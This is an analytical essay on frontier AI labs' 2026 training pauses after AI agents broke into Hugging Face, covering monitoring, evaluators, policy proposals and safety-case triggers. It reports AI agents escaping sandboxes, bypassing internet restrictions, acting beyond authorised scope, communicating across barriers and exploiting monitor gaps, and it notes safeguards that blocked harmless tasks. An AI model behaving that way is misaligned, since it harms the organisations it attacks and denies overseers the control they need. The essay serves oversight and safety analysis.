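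OpenAI also added monitoring that will continue after the pause. Before the Hugging Face break-in, it had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. It now checks a model's internal activity at each token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

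If monitoring added that 20% overhead to all training compute, a developer whose effective compute doubles every six months would fall behind its old schedule by 6 × log2(1.2) = 1.6 months, or about 48 days. This is an upper limit, because much of a developer's computing isn't subject to monitoring. But a typical lead is also about 48 days, so a company that was falling behind could be tempted to monitor less.

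It is hard to say whether OpenAI paused work for two weeks out of caution, legal pressure or concern for its reputation, but alarm was probably a bigger reason than public relations. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very little next to the cost of delaying a frontier model. Reputation must have mattered after a public break-in at another company. However, OpenAI began stopping work immediately after the incident and did not describe the pause until 18 August, so at first it got no public credit for it.

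Anthropic's case is similar, except that it had already dropped its promise to pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It did so after its own models had broken into other organisations. So a company can drop a promise and later do part of what it had promised, but outsiders can't rely on conduct that the company is free to change.

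### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that the model might reach the Critical level and two days after confirming that it had. The company limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, describes Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model and its first at the Critical level.

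The restrictions came before any known harm by Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to repair their own security weaknesses. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might stop harmless tasks, including long ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When a monitor flags an action as possibly exceeding the model's authority, some users can review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

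OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past Astra's own training, although other filters back up that training.

Astra's release fits both a hopeful and a cynical reading of the reader's prediction. OpenAI noticed that the model was dangerous and restricted the most dangerous part, but it put the rest on sale within a month, and the model's strongest abilities still existed inside the company. Restricting access gives up a small part of the revenue. OpenAI judged that the remaining risk didn't justify giving up nearly all of it by holding back the whole model.

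OpenAI made the opposite decision about its next model. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up an upgrade close to launch, before it could harm any customer. The news came through the press, whereas a company acting mainly for its reputation would presumably have announced the decision itself. Commercial self-interest may still explain part of the decision, since few businesses want an agent that does things they have not authorised.

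### The September pause and the restart

OpenAI's second pause was broader and shorter than its first. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. The consequences were trivial compared with those at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models.

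OpenAI also said that it would not resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Throwing away a partly trained model is expensive, and OpenAI could have defended keeping it. The company probably paused partly because it badly needed to look in control. The Associated Press reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites.

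The incident also showed that OpenAI had the right stopping rule, published on 18 August, but that its staff were not yet able to carry it out. Under the rule, when a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 20 September the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and people were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

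The company would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its defences further by having attackers try to break them. For these tests, it set teams of its own AI agents to escape from their restricted environments, or sandboxes. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with each other across barriers meant to keep them apart.

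OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It announced the restart only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which also describes a new offline setting for training and evaluation.

By its own account, then, OpenAI met its conditions. But in the statement quoted by The Tribune, the company said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or routes where an agent's success depends on the monitors and the people who respond to them.

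The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in those monitors. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

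### Twenty-five days

OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. Their total of 25 days is a little over a quarter of three months, the low end of Christiano's forecast for risks that look significant but subtle.

The hold on the largest planned run was longer. If it began when OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, it lasted 40 days, or 51 days with the September pause included. That total overstates the delay to OpenAI's progress, because researchers ran smaller experiments in the meantime. It is close to the typical lead of 49 days, but one company's experience can't establish that the lead limited how long the pauses lasted.

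Christiano's forecast covered the whole period before dangerous AI, which may not be over. He predicted a delay to AI in general, so OpenAI's pauses alone could not fulfil his forecast. More pauses may follow, and a decision such as shelving GPT-6.1 Astra adds a delay of unknown length. But if Astra's cybersecurity skills are an example of a danger that looks significant but subtle, the first response to such a danger was a delay of weeks.

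Progress was speeding up at the same time. In September Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. In November METR published a higher estimate, after Anthropic let it study internal data and interview staff. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate was roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

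A developer that works at twice its old pace for a year gets 12 months ahead of its old schedule. At 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, it gets 3.6 months ahead, which is still more than twice the 51 days. The speed-up was measured at Anthropic and the pauses were mostly OpenAI's, so subtracting one from the other would be too crude. But if OpenAI sped up by a similar amount, its pauses offset only part of the time it gained.

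### Calls for a slower pace

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators and put off the other two steps until others would join. Altman endorsed the idea and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

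METR studied Anthropic's pace during this period. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. Amodei had not promised to slow down alone, so this was not quite a broken promise. It fits the race model well, since a leader can sincerely want everyone to go slower and still go as fast as possible until the others agree.

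Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed publicly. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of a model over safety and security. The example partly supports him, since Meta held the model back without any agreement. But a company can delay one launch and keep training its next model. Amodei was asking for a slowdown across the industry, and no single company has much reason to slow down on its own.

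Anthropic moved quickly on the part it could do alone. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, 33 days after the essay, that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover.

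Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was at this level when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

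METR's study of research speed, which had begun well before the essay under a separate arrangement, illustrates how much redaction can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

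His explanation is reasonable, since leaked ideas do shorten the time available, but it also suits the company, because ideas kept secret are worth money. Still, Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome main finding in the same month that the company sold shares to the public. If Anthropic had wanted evaluators only for show, it would have chosen a subject less likely to draw attention.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the study shows that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a comment Mowshowitz quotes. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against the policy, along with new safety measures. Whether Anthropic agrees that it has crossed the threshold, and what it then does, will be a good test of its remaining commitments.

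OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire 65 days after Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but argues that the agreements don't meet the pledge, because assessors get the access each study needs rather than what an employee would see. Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers' intentions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

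METR's part is more ambitious. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an audit also has to inform people outside the company.

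OpenAI signed the agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face break-in. The lawsuit can't have prompted them, since OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising them. Reputation better explains the timing of the original pledge, which Altman made within a day of Amodei's essay. The evaluators also appeal to companies for a reason that has little to do with caution: according to CNA, companies present them as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down.

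### The fire alarm argument

Alexander's third possible reason for hurrying was that an early scare might bring a useful response. When Bing's chatbot threatened its users, nobody was hurt and people laughed it off. At some point, the argument goes, a stronger AI will do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone. Then everyone will agree that AI is dangerous, more of the world's best scientists will work on alignment, and competing companies may find it easier to call a truce. A scare five years before the most dangerous systems exist would be better than one five months before, because a serious response takes time. If faster progress now lengthens that interval, hurrying could be worthwhile.

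The break-in at Hugging Face was the closest event so far to such an alarm, though it killed nobody. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said 22 days after the announcement that Astra might be Critical, and confirmed it after 47 days. If a Critical model is close to the danger threshold, the world got weeks of warning rather than the long interval that the haste of earlier years was supposed to produce.

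The first clear warning seems to have come in February 2023, with Bing's threats, which gave the world more than three years to respond. But that warning was too mild to make many people act, and by the time an AI did something alarming enough, there was little time left. The argument for hurrying depends on a scare that is both early and convincing, which is hard to get because only a fairly capable system can do anything very frightening.

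Employees reacted strongly. Coxon resigned, and Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to align superintelligence. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. CNBC reports that Amodei's essay came after researchers worried about existential risk left his company, so their protests may have had some influence.

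According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to talk. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who see a problem may now hesitate to tell an evaluator, which would weaken one of the main pressures on a company to act on danger.

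The American government declined to slow AI development. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. He said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. This is the race argument again, applied to rival countries instead of rival companies.

Three weeks later Trump presented a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the largest AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. He praised their "tremendous self-policing". The companies choose their own evaluators, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators.

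The accord may have helped a little by extending the idea of outside evaluation beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. It may also have given companies an easier standard to meet. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The American government's most visible action was to endorse what two companies had already offered. It did not ignore the crisis or make it worse, which were the two outcomes Alexander had worried about.

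Some official action was already under way before the alarm. At the end of September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. New York had finalised its RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, by April, before the break-in. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the alarm did not bring that date forward.

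California's lawsuit, by contrast, clearly came after the harm. A court could make OpenAI pay for past carelessness, which might make it and other developers more careful. But lawsuits take years, and this one concerns a system OpenAI has already surpassed.

Companies can also oppose laws that would bind them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In 2023 Altman had called independent audits important. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objects only to how the bills were written, but mandatory audits are easier to trust than voluntary ones because the company can't cancel them.

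After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold talks on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). These talks are the only government response that could answer Bessent's objection to a pause, which was that China would not join it. The announcement doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

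## What follows for research done today

The United States and China may never agree to slow down, and in the meantime researchers and their funders have to choose projects. It helps to ask separately whether a project could harm people now and whether it brings dangerous AI closer, because a project can do either without the other.

### Direct risk and lost time

| Kind of research | Direct risk in late 2026 | Time it burns |
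|---|---|---|
| Scaling and new training methods | High for the newest models, especially with live tools | The most |
| Product work | Mostly low, higher for agents with broad access | Little by itself, but success attracts money and rivals |
| Safety research with capability side effects | Depends on the model under study | Usually days, occasionally much more |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | High if the sandbox fails | Very little |
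| Theory | Almost none | Usually none, but a useful idea can spread |

Several of the worst break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Testing a model doesn't make it more capable, so a developer that tests less saves almost no time and learns less about its model. Testing in a stronger sandbox is a better response.

Scale matters as much as the kind of research. A university group that trains a model of GPT-3's size today endangers nobody and probably doesn't change when dangerous models arrive. If the same group invents a training method that also works on the largest models, it still endangers nobody directly, but it may hasten the arrival of dangerous models more than anything else in the table.

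### Whether side effects should decide the choice

Safety research can have capability side effects, meaning that it makes AI more capable without aiming to. These effects are common because safety problems are often commercial problems too. For example, a model that stops confidently stating falsehoods is both safer and easier to sell.

In the comments under Conjecture's 2023 post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, one reader complained that nobody had put numbers on this, and offered three:

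- **A** is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
- **B** is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess was 10%.
- **C** is how many times worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month. The guess was 10.

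The harm from side effects, as a share of the value of the safety work, is A × B × C, or between 1% and 10%. The commenter then lowered the range to between 0.3% and 3%, because capabilities research is less than 30% of what brings dangerous AI closer, and settled on about 1%. The rest includes cheaper computing, experience with products and people training for the field.

Avoiding side effects can also reduce what safety research achieves. The commenter guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as doing less of everything. If results grow with the square root of the number of researchers, having 30% fewer researchers reduces results by about 16%. Ruling out 30% of the topics would then reduce results by about a third to two thirds, which is a very bad way to avoid a harm of a few percent.

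The commenter expected most of the disagreement to be about B. Many people who worry about AI seem to put B near 1, and for good alignment work some put it near 10. At B = 1 the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit, and at B = 10 the harm is at least as large as the benefit. Christiano and Habryka were in effect arguing about the value of B for RLHF.

C has probably risen since 2023. The commenter expected this because a lost month matters more once governments, companies and the public are using their time to prepare. If C is now 30, the original range becomes 3% to 30%. Nate Soares would presumably put C even higher, since he thinks alignment research has to happen in sequence while many people can speed up capabilities in parallel. The commenter disagreed and thought Soares had given no real evidence for this claim.

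An average can also mislead someone who is choosing a single project. Suppose that 19 of 20 safety projects have no side effects and the other has a B of 2. The average B is 10%, which matches the commenter's guess. But with A at 10% and C at 10, that one project does twice as much harm as good. So the estimate is a good reason for the field not to worry much about side effects in general, but it doesn't justify ignoring them in a project that looks like the next RLHF.

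The commenter suspected that many complaints about side effects are really complaints that the safety work doesn't help. If a method wouldn't make any dangerous system safer, it is a waste of effort whatever it does to timelines, so people should first argue about whether the method would help.

### What a small side effect costs

Suppose researchers invent a way to screen training data for examples that teach a model to deceive, and the method also makes training 2% more efficient. If capability doubles every four months, subsequent milestones arrive about 3.5 days sooner (4 × log2(1.02) = 0.114 months).

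With C at 10, the method has to bring safety research forward by more than 35 days to be worth this. If the field has 1,000 researchers, that is about 95 years of one person's work, which is a lot for one project but perhaps not for a method that every developer adopts. The comparison can also be made in terms of risk. If a full year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, 3.5 days of preparation would lower it by about 0.02 points. The method is therefore worth having if it lowers that chance by more than about 1 in 5,000.

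The loss is smaller if the developers' own engineers would soon have found the same 2%. It is larger for a funder who supports a hundred such projects, because together they would bring the danger forward by almost a year.

A method that makes training 2% *less* efficient delays the developer by about 3.5 days. Fourteen such methods would use up a typical lead of seven weeks, and careless rivals wouldn't adopt any of them. Safety methods that make training less efficient may therefore slow down mainly the companies that care most about safety. By contrast, even careless companies will want a method that slightly improves training.

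### Speeding up capabilities on purpose

Conjecture's researchers replied that they did worry about side effects, and had a policy on handling harmful information for that reason. But they were more concerned about people who deliberately advance capabilities and justify it as helping alignment. They wanted such people to have an overwhelming case, not just a plausible one, because capabilities work brings far more money and prestige than alignment work, and any group can go ahead without asking the others.

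One critic, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and at CHAI, an academic centre, did not recognise these incentives. The critic said that researchers there were more likely to feel uncomfortable about contributing to something that could end humanity, and that their friends expected them to work on safety. The critic also disliked the demand for extra scrutiny because it seemed to replace an argument.

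Conjecture's point about acting alone applies even if everyone means well. Suppose ten groups independently consider a harmful advance, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. A group that is more enthusiastic about an advance than its equally informed colleagues should treat their reluctance as evidence against pursuing it.

### What to publish

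If the leading developer discovers the 2% improvement and uses it in its own training, the frontier moves forward by 3.5 days whether or not the developer publishes the method. Secrecy then slows only its competitors, which protects its lead and revenue. To avoid advancing the frontier, the developer would have to leave the method out of its own models too. A university group, by contrast, can withhold an idea from everyone who would use it.

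Findings about failures are safer to share than training methods. A report that a model lied to its graders helps other developers check for the same behavior but gives them little help in building a stronger model. Working attacks are an exception, because criminals can use them until the victims repair their systems. Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, the company notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its conclusions after the investigation, which seems a sensible order.

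Delaying publication makes the most sense for an idea that others will find eventually but not soon. If rivals would discover it in a year, withholding it for that year prevents nearly all the acceleration that secrecy could prevent. After that, secrecy mainly keeps safety researchers from using the idea.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, wants companies to share far more. Axios' *First look* quotes him as asking for transparency about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check a company's work. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, however, worried that published details help other developers go faster. Both concerns are reasonable, and how much companies should share depends partly on what other safeguards are in place. Kokotajlo's group also wants an international deal that limits how fast anyone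 may advance, which would make a leaked training method less harmful. Without such a deal, it is probably safer to give evaluators and regulators everything and the public much less.

### Working inside a frontier developer

Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety researchers should not work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Ellen doubts that they can contain systems that other engineers keep making more complex. Ellen also argues that the safety researchers' methods help turn models into products, and that their warnings about a capability may inspire a colleague to build it. In Ellen's view, managers can reassign these researchers under commercial pressure, and employing them makes the company look responsible to recruits, customers and politicians.

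80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advertised such jobs, disagreed. It told Ellen that working at these companies can be the best step for some people, even in roles that have nothing to do with safety. A commenter gave the usual reason, that anyone who turns the job down leaves it to somebody less skilled and less concerned. The commenter also thought organisations develop shared beliefs, so a company that keeps hearing "this will kill us all if we're not really careful" from its own staff will believe it more. On this view, an engineer who builds capabilities may do more good than a member of the safety team, because colleagues expect the safety team to worry, and engineers may see work that the safety team doesn't.

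Ellen answered that the decision looks different for a community than for one applicant. If one person refuses, the company hires the next, but the companies would lose many recruits and some of their good reputation if the organisations that recommend these jobs all stopped and explained why.

Ellen also asked why nobody had blown the whistle. A commenter replied that present systems were not dangerous yet, and that people would give up their jobs and risk their freedom once someone was risking the whole human race. This applies the earlier defence of OpenAI to its employees. Ellen wanted people to speak up sooner, before the companies had too much market and political power to be restrained. Events in 2026 partly support the commenter, since some employees did resign or protest as models became dangerous. But employees who are afraid to talk, as some at OpenAI reportedly are, can't be relied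 on to warn others.

Another commenter on Conjecture's post thought OpenAI was probably bad for humanity's survival, but that Anthropic sped AI up less and had a better claim to be safer than the alternatives. The commenter expected Anthropic's work to do good on balance but felt uneasy about it and wouldn't do it personally. Conjecture's researchers reasonably asked why someone would decline to join a plan they expected to succeed.

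The argument for joining an AI company is strongest for people whose work needs access to the most capable models, such as studying how a training run produces deception. It is weak for theorists, who can work anywhere. Researchers can now also get access as embedded evaluators, without a financial stake in the company's share price.

### Four policies for the frontier

Individual choices have limited effect while companies keep training stronger models. Four proposals for dealing with this differ mainly on who can be trusted and how much time remains.

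In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should halt work toward one worldwide now. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but in their view nobody would survive this failure to learn from it, and nobody knows which step would be fatal. A halt doesn't depend on a developer noticing the danger or acting against its own interests.

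The case for a halt depends on governments enforcing it everywhere, probably for decades, and restricting chips as well as training so that computing power doesn't pile up. The risk from AI also has to be large. Someone who puts it at 1% and cares only about people alive today would reject a long halt because many of them might miss out on a cure, but someone who puts it at 90% would readily accept one.

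The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Researchers would have a decade to work cautiously on solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while the economy still grew very fast. Kokotajlo argues that a delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings.

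This plan works only if the two governments can check on each other and then use the time well. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all, so it is now asking for a delay of about thirteen years. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it will grow about 37-fold in that time. The deal would have to become stricter every year just to keep AI where it was. At present death rates, about 800 million people would die during the delay, and a well-behaved superintelligence might have saved some of them.

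Most people would want to delay superintelligent AI if it had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, so the case for a delay doesn't depend on that outcome being inevitable. Semafor reports that people who want faster progress dismissed Plan A because they don't believe it is inevitable. A better objection is that the plan may not be politically feasible. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list, not a prediction, and Kokotajlo says it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even if the audience probably won't listen. The group has since turned to smaller measures as well, such as verified disclosures of how companies use their computers.

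Holden Karnofsky has favoured letting developers continue under conditional commitments. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree in advance on what evidence would worry them, and nobody has to give up anything until that evidence appears. A politician or chief executive who thinks the risk is small can promise this much more easily than a halt.

Commitments of this kind work only if tests reveal the danger in time and the developer keeps its word even when that could delay a launch. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how unreliable such a promise is when a company makes it alone. OpenAI's leaders now want the same commitments to cover the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they asked all leading developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful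 systems, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. They did not say who would enforce this requirement.

Bostrom would hurry to develop advanced AI and then pause. His main reason for hurrying is the benefit of getting there sooner. This policy makes sense only if time late in development is much more valuable than time now, someone will actually pause, and most moral weight goes to people alive today.

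A commenter under Conjecture's post described an imaginary case where hurrying capabilities research is clearly good, but it relies on a five-year pause that doesn't follow real bursts of progress. In this case, AGI is exactly ten years away, and pressing a button immediately completes the next five years of capabilities research. That research then stops for five years before continuing as it would have done. AGI arrives on the same day as before, and safety researchers have had stronger systems to study for five years.

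The four policies differ on whether to train the next, stronger model. Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid it, and the AI Futures Project would allow it slowly and under inspection. Conditional commitments would let the developer train it once safeguards were good enough, and Bostrom would want it trained soon. But all four policies need better containment, ways to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, and ways for rivals to verify each other's promises. A researcher who can't decide between the policies could reasonably work on one of these.

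### Who pulls the trigger

A conditional commitment needs a trigger, which is a stated result that obliges the developer to act. At most companies, insiders decide whether the trigger has been reached. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists the bodies involved in that decision: Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, several internal councils at Google DeepMind, and at OpenAI an advisory group that reports to the leadership and a board committee.

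OpenAI has since tried to make it easier for one worried person to stop a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's Chinese news report on the September guidelines, describes a review in which senior leaders, such as the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head of research, can each veto the run. Before they meet, someone outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer.

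Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of recognising that a run is unsafe. If they judge independently, a majority vote stops the run 65% of the time, and letting any one of them veto it stops it 94% of the time. But they read the same documents and work for the same employer, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. An outside reviewer with a veto would therefore add more protection than another company executive.

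Outsiders may get more say in frontier AI research. In September, The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that California had enacted two laws creating a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Neither arrangement yet lets outsiders stop a training run.

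### What to measure

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki proposed that all developers measure progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he wants common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

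Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger. A developer can compute it throughout training without waiting weeks for experts, and no model can reach a perfect score that hides further progress, as Astra did on ExploitBench. But it is a poor measure of the harm a model could do. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, cites TechCrunch as saying that Pachocki admits the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains have driven much of the progress since 2024. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

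So perplexity would work better as an early warning than as the only trigger. A fall to an agreed level could require the developer to stop and run slower tests of specific dangers, such as attacks on hardened systems. OpenAI wants developers to pass the first limit only if they can still monitor their models reliably. This is sensible because the danger depends on the gap between what a model can do and what people can catch it doing.

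### How much margin to leave

A trigger at the danger threshold itself would come too late. Suppose a model's true capability may be up to e times what a test shows, the test takes T months, and capability doubles every d months while training continues. The trigger then has to be below the danger level by a factor of

e × 2^(T/d).

If a test may be wrong by a factor of 2 and takes two months, and capability doubles every four months, the combined factor is 2 × 2^(2/4), or about 2.8. A model that tests at the trigger could already be twice as capable as it seemed, and its capability would have grown by another 41% before anyone saw the result.

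| Possible test error | Time until the result | Capability doubles every | Required margin | Trigger comes before the danger level by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 2 months | 4 months | 2.8 | 6 months |
| Factor of 2 | 2 months | 2 months | 4.0 | 4 months |
| Factor of 3 | 2 months | 4 months | 4.2 | 8.3 months |
| Factor of 2 | 5 months | 4 months | 4.8 | 9 months |

The last row is for a developer that tests only every three months. A model can then pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next is finished. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies typically plan tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. The tests during training matter most for a trigger meant to stop training.

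A developer could shrink the margin by stopping training whenever it tests. Capability wouldn't grow during the tests, so the margin would only need to include the factor of 2 for error. But a two-month stop is longer than the typical lead of seven weeks.

The wider margin has the same problem. A company that obeys its own trigger stops six months before the danger level, and a rival seven weeks behind soon overtakes the company. If the company is free to move the trigger, it will face great pressure to decide that its tests are more accurate than it had thought. A margin of this size is realistic only if the main competitors use the same one.

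### Proof of danger or proof of safety

Every trigger also needs a rule for unclear evidence. Scott Alexander's environmentalist feared that ExxonMobil would wait for proof of danger. The rule could instead require the developer to show that the work is safe before it starts.

The choice of risk threshold can matter more than the test result. Suppose a planned training run has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a test flags 60% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. The chance that the run is dangerous rises to 24% if it is flagged and falls to 2.3% if it passes. A company that stops only when danger is more likely than not will go ahead with either result, while a company that requires the risk to be below 1% won't go ahead with either. The second company would need three passes in a row, from tests whose errors are independent.

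Other industries with dangerous equipment use safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well, including training. This is clearly the better scope after the break-ins of 2026, because the models involved did their damage before release.

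OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adopts much of this. It was posted on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

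The documents have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the details. Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and block the run if this reaches a set level. Otherwise, a model could pass three tests in a row just because it recognised each one as a test. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to write reasoning that scores well. The company should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody, including the agents, can alter.

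OpenAI also wants training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a new hole in the sandbox, the company should pause every run that relied on it. Its staff hesitated in that situation on 20 September.

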